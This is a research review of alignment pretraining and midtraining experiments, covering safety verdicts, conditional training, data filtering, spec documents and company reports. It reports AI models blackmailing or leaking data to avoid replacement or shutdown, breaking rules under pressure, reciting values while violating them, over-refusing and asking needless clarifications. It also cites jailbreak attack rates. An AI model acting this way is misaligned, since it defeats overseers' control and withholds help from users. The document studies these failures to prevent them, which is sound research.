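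These results depended on mixing the 30 or so original fine-tuning examples into the new data and on changing the template that formats each conversation so that every reply opened with the start of a verdict. Without these precautions, the attack success rate rose from zero to 20.8% after the mathematics training, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after training on harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can easily take both precautions, but someone who downloads an open model may take neither.

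Li and colleagues also tried a richer verdict that included a short hint about the next segment. This lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks to 0.3%, but after mathematics training without verdicts, harmful requests still succeeded 33.5% of the time. The verdicts are therefore least durable in open models, which are also the hardest to repair. They are more useful to a company that keeps control of its model, but that company could also protect the model against benign fine-tuning by using verdicts only during fine-tuning.

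### Feedback from the start or only at the end

Labelling pretraining text is an older idea. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens, aiming to make them avoid offensive text, personal information and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Although the title mentions human preferences, the feedback came from automatic scorers, such as a classifier for toxic comments.

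They compared five ways of using the scores, and conditional training gave the best overall results. It starts by giving each sentence $x^i$ a reward $R(x^i)$, for example the negative of its probability of being toxic. A marker $c^i$ then goes in front of the sentence. It is a "good" marker if the reward reaches a threshold $t$ and a "bad" marker otherwise. The model learns to predict the text and markers together, by maximising

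$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence. To get inoffensive text, the developer puts a good marker at the start and lets the model continue. The model has still learned from the offensive sentences, but it has learned them as examples of what follows a bad marker.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On most capability tests the model did about as well as one with standard pretraining, but it was worse at writing working code. Removing low-scoring documents also improved behaviour a great deal, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output further than any other method did from the output of a much stronger model. Korbak and colleagues treated that distance as a loss of general capability.

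They then compared feedback throughout pretraining with feedback only at the end. For the late versions, they switched models from standard pretraining to conditional training for the last 50% or 10% of the tokens. The table shows the results for personal information, where lower scores are better.

| Feedback used for | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| All of pretraining | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 0.0018 |
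| Last 10% | 0.0023 |

(The paper's text gives 3.3 billion training tokens for the last row, but the set-up shows that it should be about 330 million.) Feedback throughout training also made the model harder to attack. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to extract as much personal information from this model as it extracted in one round from a model given feedback only late in training.

In this comparison, models that started earlier also got more feedback. The model in the first row was trained on ten times as many labelled tokens as the model in the last row, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Korbak and colleagues say that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Sam and colleagues later found that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

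The late versions were also at a disadvantage because introducing the markers to a model that had never seen them made its behaviour and capability worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run.

Still, 10% of training is a lot of late feedback. Korbak and colleagues cite an instruction-tuning project that used between 0.2% and 1.6%. If late feedback is weaker even at 10%, a developer probably can't match early feedback with a normal amount of fine-tuning, at least for habits as widespread in web text as these. However, the experiment doesn't include a separate round of alignment fine-tuning after pretraining with feedback, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning early feedback could save.

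### Adding toxic data to make detoxification easier

Korbak and colleagues argued that a model should see undesirable text and learn not to imitate it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed the safety verdicts, took this idea further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added unlabelled text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to a clean web corpus. The base models became more toxic, but methods applied after pretraining could remove the toxicity with less loss of general capability.

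Their explanation starts from the crowding that Young's theory also describes: a model has more features, or concepts, than dimensions, so the directions that represent them in its activations have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless feature. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the harmless feature, which may damage an unrelated skill. With an entanglement of 0.4, the side effect is half as large.

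Li, Chen and colleagues first tested this on a tiny network that had to store 12 features in four dimensions. One group of features was heavily entangled with others when it was rare in the training data, and its entanglement fell towards the average as it became more common. A clean corpus makes toxicity rare, so a language model trained on one could also entangle toxicity heavily with other features.

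They then trained models of about a billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of clean text, plus 4chan text in shares from 0% to 25%, with two training runs per mixture. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations slightly more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none. The average gain was only about a percentage point, but classifiers became very accurate on more of the model's components, and the next step relies on those components.

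That step was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 components away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the clean model with the model that had 10% toxic data, at three steering strengths. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and the scores run from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, and Li, Chen and colleagues use it to measure the alignment tax.

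| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

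The stages are complements here too. Toxic pretraining data raised the Toxigen score by 8.1 points without steering but lowered it by 20 points with weak steering, an interaction of about −28 points.

The fairest comparison holds toxicity roughly constant and measures each model's loss relative to that of the clean, unsteered model. The clean model needed strong steering to bring its Toxigen score below 20, and this raised its loss by 0.28. The model trained with toxic data needed only weak steering, and its loss ended up 0.05 above the same reference. These increases correspond to rises of about 32% ($e^{0.28} \approx 1.32$) and 5% in perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token.

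The benefit of pretraining on toxic data was smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts. Reaching a score of about 20 raised the loss by 0.12 with clean data and 0.05 with toxic data. For a score of 13 or 14, the increases were 0.28 and 0.25, so the benefit nearly disappeared. Li, Chen and colleagues ran general knowledge tests only on the base models, and those scores barely changed with the amount of toxic data. The evidence that toxic data made detoxification less harmful to capability is therefore limited to the loss figures, which don't show which skills suffered.

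A moderate share of toxic data worked best. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then began to rise again, although it stayed below the clean model's level. Toxigen scores after preference training followed a similar curve, at 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 for shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score much less, from 39.3 to 37.5 at best, and its loss rose steadily with the share of toxic data. The benefit therefore depends on the method used later, and a developer who used only supervised fine-tuning would gain little from the 4chan text.

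Li, Chen and colleagues also tried GCG attacks with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time with clean data and 38.5% with toxic data, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding toxic data to pretraining requires no rewriting or synthetic documents, so the data costs little to prepare. But without steering, the model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 46.1 against 31.2 on Real Toxicity Prompts. If further training moves a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, as seemed to happen with SafeLM, adding toxic data could make the initial alignment cheaper but later repairs more expensive. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test later fine-tuning. Labelling the toxic data, as in conditional training, looks safer because the model learns about toxic text without learning to produce it by default.

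### How far the case against filtering goes

These findings and the poor results from training on safe pages alone in the SafeLM experiments are evidence against removing all undesirable text and relying on fine-tuning for the rest of alignment. Filtering can also fail when a model infers harmful answers from harmless facts. Li and colleagues (the safety-verdict team) built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs, to study this.

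It contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some safe and some unsafe. A text can go forward, from a drug to its outcome, or in reverse, from an outcome to a drug that causes it. Only reverse texts about unsafe outcomes count as harmful, such as one that answers a request for a drug that causes heart failure. A forward text saying that a drug causes heart failure is a useful warning.

The light filter removed only the harmful combination. The model could still learn from the warnings which drugs cause heart failure and from the safe examples how to answer questions in reverse, then combine the two. Attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time with a prefilled reply and 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful texts as explicit warnings gave higher rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Adding verdicts to both the lightly filtered data and fine-tuning reduced the rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with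 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions. With verdicts only in fine-tuning, attacks that began the model's reply with a false "safe" verdict succeeded 44.2% of the time.

The strict filter removed every unsafe outcome, but general accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. This drop is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because the accuracy test includes questions about harmful side effects, which the filtered model had no chance to learn. If those questions make up a third of the test and the model answered them as well as the others before filtering, getting them all wrong would lower accuracy by about 24 points, more than the actual drop of 19.6. The strict filter may therefore have done little damage to the model's other knowledge, although a doctor would still need the missing information about side effects.

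Filtering seems to work better for keeping a model from knowing something than for changing how it behaves. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, even though filtering toxic or generally harmful text had sometimes left safety-tuned models easier to attack. The paper suggests that the results differ because filtering can suppress specialised scientific knowledge, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with a harmful request doesn't depend on such knowledge.

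A more precise filter can make fine-tuning easier. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data. One filter removed whole medical documents, and another removed only the medical words and phrases within documents. They then taught the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

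The model pretrained without the medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model pretrained without the medical documents learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Whether fine-tuning became easier or caused severe over-refusal therefore depended on the kind of filter.

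Rathi and Radford suggest that the first model had an easy task because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to identify this way because abusive posts mostly consist of ordinary words. Relying on familiarity also limits what fine-tuning can do afterwards. Models trained on filtered data had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted to allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other would probably need to keep some medical text in the training data.

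## Experiments that vary the amount of alignment fine-tuning

The safety-verdict experiment compared fine-tuning data with verdicts to data without them. A developer who hopes to save on fine-tuning needs to know what happens in between, with a tenth or a fortieth of the usual examples. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Chloe Li and colleagues, reports the most direct test so far. Their models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples after training on 41 million tokens of documents about how the models should behave. An independent replication found a large benefit on one of the paper's two models and a small one on the other. On a separate task, it found that 164 clear examples could do as much as tens of millions of tokens of documents.

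### Documents first, demonstrations second

A model spec is a text in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Developers usually teach it through demonstrations, which are conversations where the assistant acts as the spec requires. Li and colleagues suspected that demonstrations leave the lesson open, because many different principles could lead to the same good answer. Their method, which Google DeepMind has since adapted for Gemini 3 Flash, adds a stage before the demonstrations:

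1. Write a spec that explains the reasons for the intended behaviour.
2. Have a language model write documents that discuss the spec, such as internal memos, research reports and blog posts.
3. Train the model on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. Fine-tune it on demonstrations.

Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with cheese. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordable things, or American things, or might just like cream cheese. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by American values. They then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first model's answers favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second model's answers were more pro-American on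 economic and cultural questions.

Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present a preference as a consequence of a value, not just mention the two side by side.

The effect is less reliable on other models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models and calculated the interaction between documents and fine-tuning for each value. Higher scores are better here, so a positive interaction means the two stages are complements. Of the twelve interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had an interaction of 16 percentage points for American values and none for affordability, while Mistral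 Nemo had 20 points for affordability and almost none for American values. After training on the documents about American values, three of the models were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them.

Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency may be due to chance, because they trained each model only once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs.

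### An email agent that learns it may be replaced

The main experiment tested a more realistic safety problem. The model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

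The demonstrations were single exchanges with no tools and no chance to sabotage anyone, so the model had to generalize from them to a very different setting. In one version of the data, the assistant wrote out its reasoning before answering.

The table shows misalignment rates in per cent. The last two columns show the rates Baines and colleagues found when they re-tested models that Li and colleagues had released.

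| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5, re-tested | Qwen3, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68 | 54 | 67.4 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48 | 14 | 47.9 | 14.0 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with reasoning | 5 | 7 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

The effect for Qwen2.5 is large and persists in the re-test. For Qwen3, fine-tuning accounts for most of the effect, and the documents' contribution falls from seven points to about three in the re-test. Baines and colleagues also retrained that Qwen3 model themselves and got 10.9%.

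On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning did better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. Some developers would pay for a method that avoids training on reasoning, because they read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, and training the model to write good-looking reasoning could make this check less trustworthy.

The way the spec was written also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with a version that explained the values behind them and a version that split them into many subrules, using the same number of training tokens for each. With the bare list, Qwen2.5 justified harmful actions with distorted readings of its rules in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations, so a developer can get a better result by rewriting the spec, without spending more on training.

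Alibaba had already post-trained both Qwen models before Li and colleagues started. Li and colleagues therefore added their documents after post-training, whereas even the last of Tice and colleagues' late versions added them before it. Strictly speaking, the email experiment is not alignment pretraining, unlike the cheese experiment, which used a base model. The email experiment shows that documents can make a small amount of later fine-tuning more effective, but not whether the benefit would survive if the documents went into a base model and all of post-training came afterwards.

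### Reading the dose curve

The models trained on documents did better at almost every number of demonstrations tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5 trained on documents reached the same misalignment rate with about 40 times fewer demonstrations. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did.

These factors depend on which dataset sizes are compared. The largest dataset was only 64 times the size of the smallest, so a factor of 60 must come from comparing the two ends of the range, where roughly 1,300 demonstrations after the documents match 80,000 without them. The factor could be quite different elsewhere on the curve. With reasoning, the two Qwen3 curves meet at the largest sizes, where both models have misalignment rates near zero. A developer with 80,000 such demonstrations may gain nothing from the documents, or this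 test may be too easy to show the benefit.

Each point on the curve also comes from a single training run, and a small error in the misalignment rate can cause a large error in the estimated saving. If every doubling of the data lowers the rate by five percentage points, a chance error of five percentage points changes the estimated saving by a factor of two. I trust the direction of the Qwen2.5 result but treat the 40 as a rough estimate.

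### When 41 million tokens pay for themselves

Suppose a developer needs $N_0$ demonstrations without the documents and $N_1$ with them, and the documents contain $M$ tokens. The documents save training tokens only if the average demonstration is longer than

$$L^* = \frac{M}{N_0 - N_1}$$

If 2,000 demonstrations replace 80,000, this is 41,000,000 / 78,000, or about 526 tokens. The table applies the same sum to the other factors.

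| Case | Demonstrations without documents | Demonstrations with documents | Break-even length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, factor of 40 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 526 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning, factor of 60 | 80,000 | 1,333 | 521 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, factor of 10 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 569 |
| The same factor in a smaller project | 12,500 | 1,250 | 3,644 |

The last row matters for most developers. Even a tenfold reduction saves few tokens for a developer who would have used only 12,500 demonstrations.

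Demonstrations vary widely in length. The assistant's answers in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) averaged 74 tokens. At that length, 78,000 demonstrations would total 5.8 million tokens, a seventh as many as the documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used about 10,000 transcripts totalling 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 each. At that length, 78,000 demonstrations would total 234 million tokens, nearly six times as many as the documents. Short answers without reasoning are probably below the break-even length, and answers with long reasoning are probably above it.

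The threshold also depends on the training recipe. It halves to 263 tokens if the developer goes through the demonstrations twice and the documents once, and doubles to 1,051 if the developer mixes the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text to prevent forgetting, as Baines and colleagues did. Li and colleagues did not vary the number of documents, so fewer might also be enough.

Someone also has to generate both kinds of data. Let $g_d$ and $g_s$ be the cost of generating one usable token of documents and of demonstrations, and $t$ the cost of training on a token. The break-even length becomes

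$$L^* = \frac{M\,(g_d + t)}{(N_0 - N_1)\,(g_s + t)}$$

If both kinds of text cost the same to generate, the threshold stays at 526 tokens. Baines and colleagues had a model write each document and rewrite it once. After a judge and other checks, 80.6% of the documents in their main batches remained, so they generated about 2.5 tokens for each token kept. For one set of demonstrations, Kutasov and colleagues drafted and then revised both the question and the answer, which takes about two tokens for each token kept. With those figures, and if training cost is small enough to ignore, the threshold rises to about 650 tokens.

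None of these sums is large next to pretraining. Forty-one million tokens is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the 500 billion on which Tice and colleagues pretrained each model. The bigger saving may be in human checking. At two minutes per demonstration, people could read 2,000 in 67 hours, while 80,000 would take about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. (Nobody would read all 41 million tokens of documents either, so this saving assumes that an automated judge is good enough for them.)

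### Saving with better demonstrations instead

Better demonstrations can also reduce the number a developer needs. Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down temptations similar to those in the test. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When they had the assistant reason more openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%.

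They then got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This 28-fold reduction required no documents, yet it falls within the range that Li and colleagues report from adding them. The reductions from better demonstrations and from documents may overlap. Kutasov and colleagues find that documents and good demonstrations work best together, but a developer with mediocre demonstrations should probably improve those first.

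Baines and colleagues' main experiment gives an exchange rate even less favorable to alignment pretraining. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crews that have had the least work, or choose the cheapest crew. All the models got 8,192 fine-tuning examples. In the ambiguous set, the crew the charter favored was always the cheapest. In another set, 164 examples (2%) showed the clerk following the charter when another crew was cheaper.

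The table shows how often (in per cent) each model followed the charter when the two rules disagreed. The Gemma models are open models from Google, and GLM-4.5-Air is an open model with about 110 billion parameters. Models that did not train on charter documents trained on ordinary text instead.

| Model and amount of charter documents | Neither | Documents only | 164 clear examples only | Both |
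|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50M tokens | 22 | 65 | 65 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190M tokens | 43 | 75 | 85 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190M tokens | 37 | 90 | 77 | 92 |

The 164 clear examples contain at most about 200,000 tokens, at 300 to 1,200 tokens each. They had the same effect as 50 million tokens of documents on the smaller Gemma model, and a larger effect than 190 million tokens of documents on the larger one. On GLM-4.5-Air the documents had the larger effect, but 11% of the answers from the model that got the clear examples but no documents were unreadable, which lowered its score. When all 8,192 examples were clear, every model in the table followed the charter at least 96% of the time, with or without documents.

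In these experiments, alignment pretraining and fine-tuning can substitute for each other, and the fine-tuning examples cost far less than the pretraining documents. Each result comes from one training run on a simple artificial task. Even so, paying for documents to teach a behaviour is hard to justify when a developer can demonstrate it clearly in a few hundred examples.

### Behaviour that no demonstration covers

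The case for documents is stronger for behaviour that the demonstrations leave out, as in the email test. Baines and colleagues checked this by demonstrating five of the charter's seven clauses and testing the other two, which appeared only in the documents. The documents raised correct choices on those two clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the larger Gemma. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without working through any cases, so documents may help less in situations too unusual to illustrate.

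Extra fine-tuning can undo some of what the documents taught. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used only half of those rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 90% after 256 examples and 91% after 1,024. Use of the other rules fell from 75% to 68% and then to 50%. Almost all the benefit came from the first 256 examples and the rest mainly did harm, which is a reason to fine-tune less regardless of cost.

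Smaller datasets still have to be clean. When Baines and colleagues changed 2% of the ambiguous examples so that the clerk chose the cheaper crew instead of following the charter, GLM-4.5-Air went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents. The model still answered questions about the charter's rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

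The email test was also sensitive to bad examples, though less so. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's demonstrations with answers that violated the spec. The misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% for the model with documents and from 44% to 65% for the model without them. When 20% of the answers were bad, the model with documents was no better than the original Qwen.

Li and colleagues had reported much greater resistance to bad data. However, their curve for that experiment starts at a misalignment rate of about 50% with no bad data, whereas their main result for the same condition is 5%. A model that starts at 50% has little room to get worse, so the replication is the better guide. Documents reduced the damage at every level of contamination that Baines and colleagues tried, but a developer who relies on the documents still has to check the fine-tuning data carefully.

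### Whether the saving lasts

Reducing the first round of fine-tuning matters less if later training removes the benefit. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion towards animals, training one model on documents and another on questions and answers. The document-trained model scored 77% on their test, and the other scored 40%. But the document-trained model also learned from 27 times as many tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million), so the format of the data may explain only part of the difference. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

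Reinforcement learning is a harder test, which Li and colleagues did not try, according to The Decoder. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the crew task, without letting the model reason first, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 points. OpenAI likewise found that the effects of its documents mostly faded during reasoning training. At Anthropic, however, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's consisted of mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The effects of documents may last better when later training encourages the same behavior.

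### Capability and refusals

The misalignment rates above do not show whether two of the three possible savings occur. Baines and colleagues looked for side effects in GLM-4.5-Air after midtraining it on 190 million tokens of documents and fine-tuning it on ambiguous examples. Compared with the model without midtraining, knowledge on MMLU was nearly unchanged, instruction-following on IFEval was slightly worse, and over-refusal was somewhat higher. The documents were about trading crews and did not mention refusing harmful requests, so the extra refusals probably came from the additional training itself. Documents about safety might have a different effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report no loss of capability from their much smaller set of documents.

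These checks measure any harm from adding the documents, but not the benefit of fine-tuning less. A useful way to measure that benefit is to compare two models that reach the same level of alignment on the dose curve, such as Qwen2.5 trained on the documents plus 2,000 demonstrations and Qwen2.5 trained on 80,000 demonstrations alone. If alignment fine-tuning damages other skills, the first model should score higher on general tests and refuse fewer harmless requests.

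## Reports from companies working on large commercial models

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each trained commercial models, or models of similar size, on documents about well-behaved AI. Google DeepMind improved Gemini 3 Flash on most of its safety tests with no clear loss of ability, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, which often damaged the model. Anthropic has used such methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5. OpenAI found little benefit in realistic use. None of the three companies reports that training on these documents reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed.

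### Teaching Gemini 3 Flash a list of traits

The DeepMind team published its informal update in June 2026. It had started with a short list of traits that it wanted Gemini to have, and its method adapts Model Spec Midtraining. For midtraining, the team generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini has these traits. For supervised fine-tuning, it generated conversations in which the assistant shows the traits without mentioning the list. The conversations took several steps to produce:

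1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, invents a situation in which one of the traits matters and writes it up as a user's question.
2. A critic checks that the question is realistic. If a model's default answer is full of platitudes, the question may need changing so that it demands more thought.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers the question with the trait described in its system prompt.
4. In a separate conversation, it revises the answer to fit the trait better without overacting.
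5. Automatic checks discard poor answers and near-duplicates. The team then removes the system prompt, so that Flash learns to behave this way without being told to.

These conversations consisted of a single question and answer, usually about a difficult personal or professional decision. The four safety tests were deliberately different:

- The model plays a therapist, and a second model plays a client who tries to make it endorse increasingly extreme delusions.
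- The model uses tools under strong pressure to meet a target, which it can do by breaking a rule.
- The model handles emails and discovers a threat to its goals or independence. It can respond by leaking information.
- An auditor model has five turns to make it violate one of the listed traits, and changes tactics according to how it responds.

The team checked capability by comparing chat answers side by side with those of a baseline model and by running the programming test SWE-Bench. The baseline had gone through Gemini's ordinary supervised fine-tuning without synthetic data.

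Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests, some mildly and others significantly. Midtraining on the documents improved most of them, and its benefit often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. Capability stayed mostly unchanged. The team had used the auditing test to guide its improvements, so the other three are better evidence that the traits carried over to new situations.

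A developer with limited staff should probably start with the conversations, which helped on every test and gave the team less trouble. The team also tried preference training that contrasts good answers with answers written without the trait. It sometimes worked slightly better than supervised fine-tuning but was harder to keep stable, and the team doesn't recommend it.

The tested models had not gone through reinforcement learning, so they differed somewhat from the models people use. This may matter little for Gemini. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two sets behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that invited cheating. The team warns against assuming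 the same of other model families. If the result holds for Gemini, any saving from documents would probably have to come from supervised fine-tuning, since the later stages seem to change safety little.

### The failed attempts

The flat capability scores come from the versions that worked. Before reaching those versions, DeepMind's team spent "many FTE weeks" (weeks of full-time staff work) on midtraining without a positive result, and it frequently saw severe losses of capability. A team trying the method for the first time should expect some similar setbacks, even if its final model is as good as DeepMind's.

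Some of the early models had learned about the traits without acquiring them. They listed more of the right principles than before when asked to name important ones for an AI, but they didn't reliably follow them in conversation. Similarly, when Baines and colleagues let a model reason before it assigned trading crews, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A developer who tests only what a model can recite may therefore stop training too early, but tests of behaviour over several turns take more work to build.

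Another problem was that the synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, and training on them sometimes made Gemini worse at using tools. Google DeepMind explains in a later version of the update that a model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it, which a safety test can miscount as a refusal to do something wrong. The developer would then record the loss of skill as a gain in safety.

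The oddest failure came from an attempt to teach "appropriate agency". The team generated examples in which the assistant asks for more detail when a question is vague. Every example was reasonable, but the trained model constantly asked for clarification, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

According to the team, a model shown too many cases of "if X, then Y" may learn "always do Y". If every question in the data is vague, a model that always asks for detail predicts the data just as well as one that asks only when it needs to. Their predictions would differ on clear questions with direct answers, but the synthetic data had too few of these. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk, that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping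 the user.

The total cost of alignment should include failures like this as well as over-refusal. DeepMind describes no test for either problem, so a milder version could have remained in the final models.

### Which remedies the team tested

The team changed many things between its failures and its successes, and it tested few of them separately.

| Change | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|
| Midtraining a pretrained checkpoint instead of a post-trained one | The team's guess, with no separate test |
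| Mixing ordinary fine-tuning data with the synthetic conversations | Less strange behaviour than with synthetic data alone at the end |
| Removing repeated patterns | A test on two patterns in the conversations, none on the documents |
| Planning which trait each document shows, how and why | No separate test |
| Criticising and rewriting each document | No separate test |
| Explaining how to balance the traits and when to set them aside | Early failures with a bare list, but no separate test |

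A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in training. Midtraining a post-trained checkpoint can erase the chat skills it has learned. Midtraining a pretrained checkpoint avoids this because those skills are taught afterwards. This explanation fits the results from OpenAI, which added the documents before post-training and found no significant loss of ability. The drawback of midtraining before post-training is that the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning for every new version of the documents.

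Baines and colleagues tried a shortcut they call grafting. They midtrained a base model, calculated how much each parameter had changed, and added those changes to the version Google had already post-trained. After further fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the grafted model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. The effect was weaker than in their other models, but that may be due to the model rather than to grafting.

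Mixing in ordinary data addresses the clarification problem because it supplies the everyday questions that synthetic data leaves out. It also gives the model practice with tools. The team found that mixing the data worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning followed by a round of purely synthetic data.

The team had a language model read batches of examples and list the patterns they shared. The team kept the patterns that turned up in more than one batch, then counted how often each appeared in a larger sample. One common pattern in the documents was a character who criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team thinks this taught the model a muddled lesson.

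In a follow-up experiment, the team removed every conversation that showed one of two common patterns and trained the model again. Removing conversations that opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the user lowered the share of answers that opened this way from 52% to 41%. Removing conversations that opened by validating the user's feelings lowered the share of answers that did so from 26% to 20%. This second removal made no difference on the test of whether the model endorses delusions, although the team had suspected that emotional validation was making it do so.

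Each habit became only about a fifth less common, perhaps because Gemini had also learned it elsewhere. Removing unwanted behaviour from ordinary fine-tuning data can be just as disappointing. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* says such filtering often works surprisingly poorly, and investigates traits such as negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. A fair comparison should therefore count the easily overlooked work of debugging fine-tuning as well as the work of debugging midtraining.

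### Teaching Claude the reasons for its values

At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tried to explain why, in tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with access to email. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave it another name.

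They tested this by training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They then fine-tuned the model on general chats and compared it with one that hadn't been trained on the stories. Training on the stories significantly reduced misalignment, even though they weren't about blackmail.

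Larger collections worked better. A mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles difficult conversations with good "mental health" (for example, by setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism) reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

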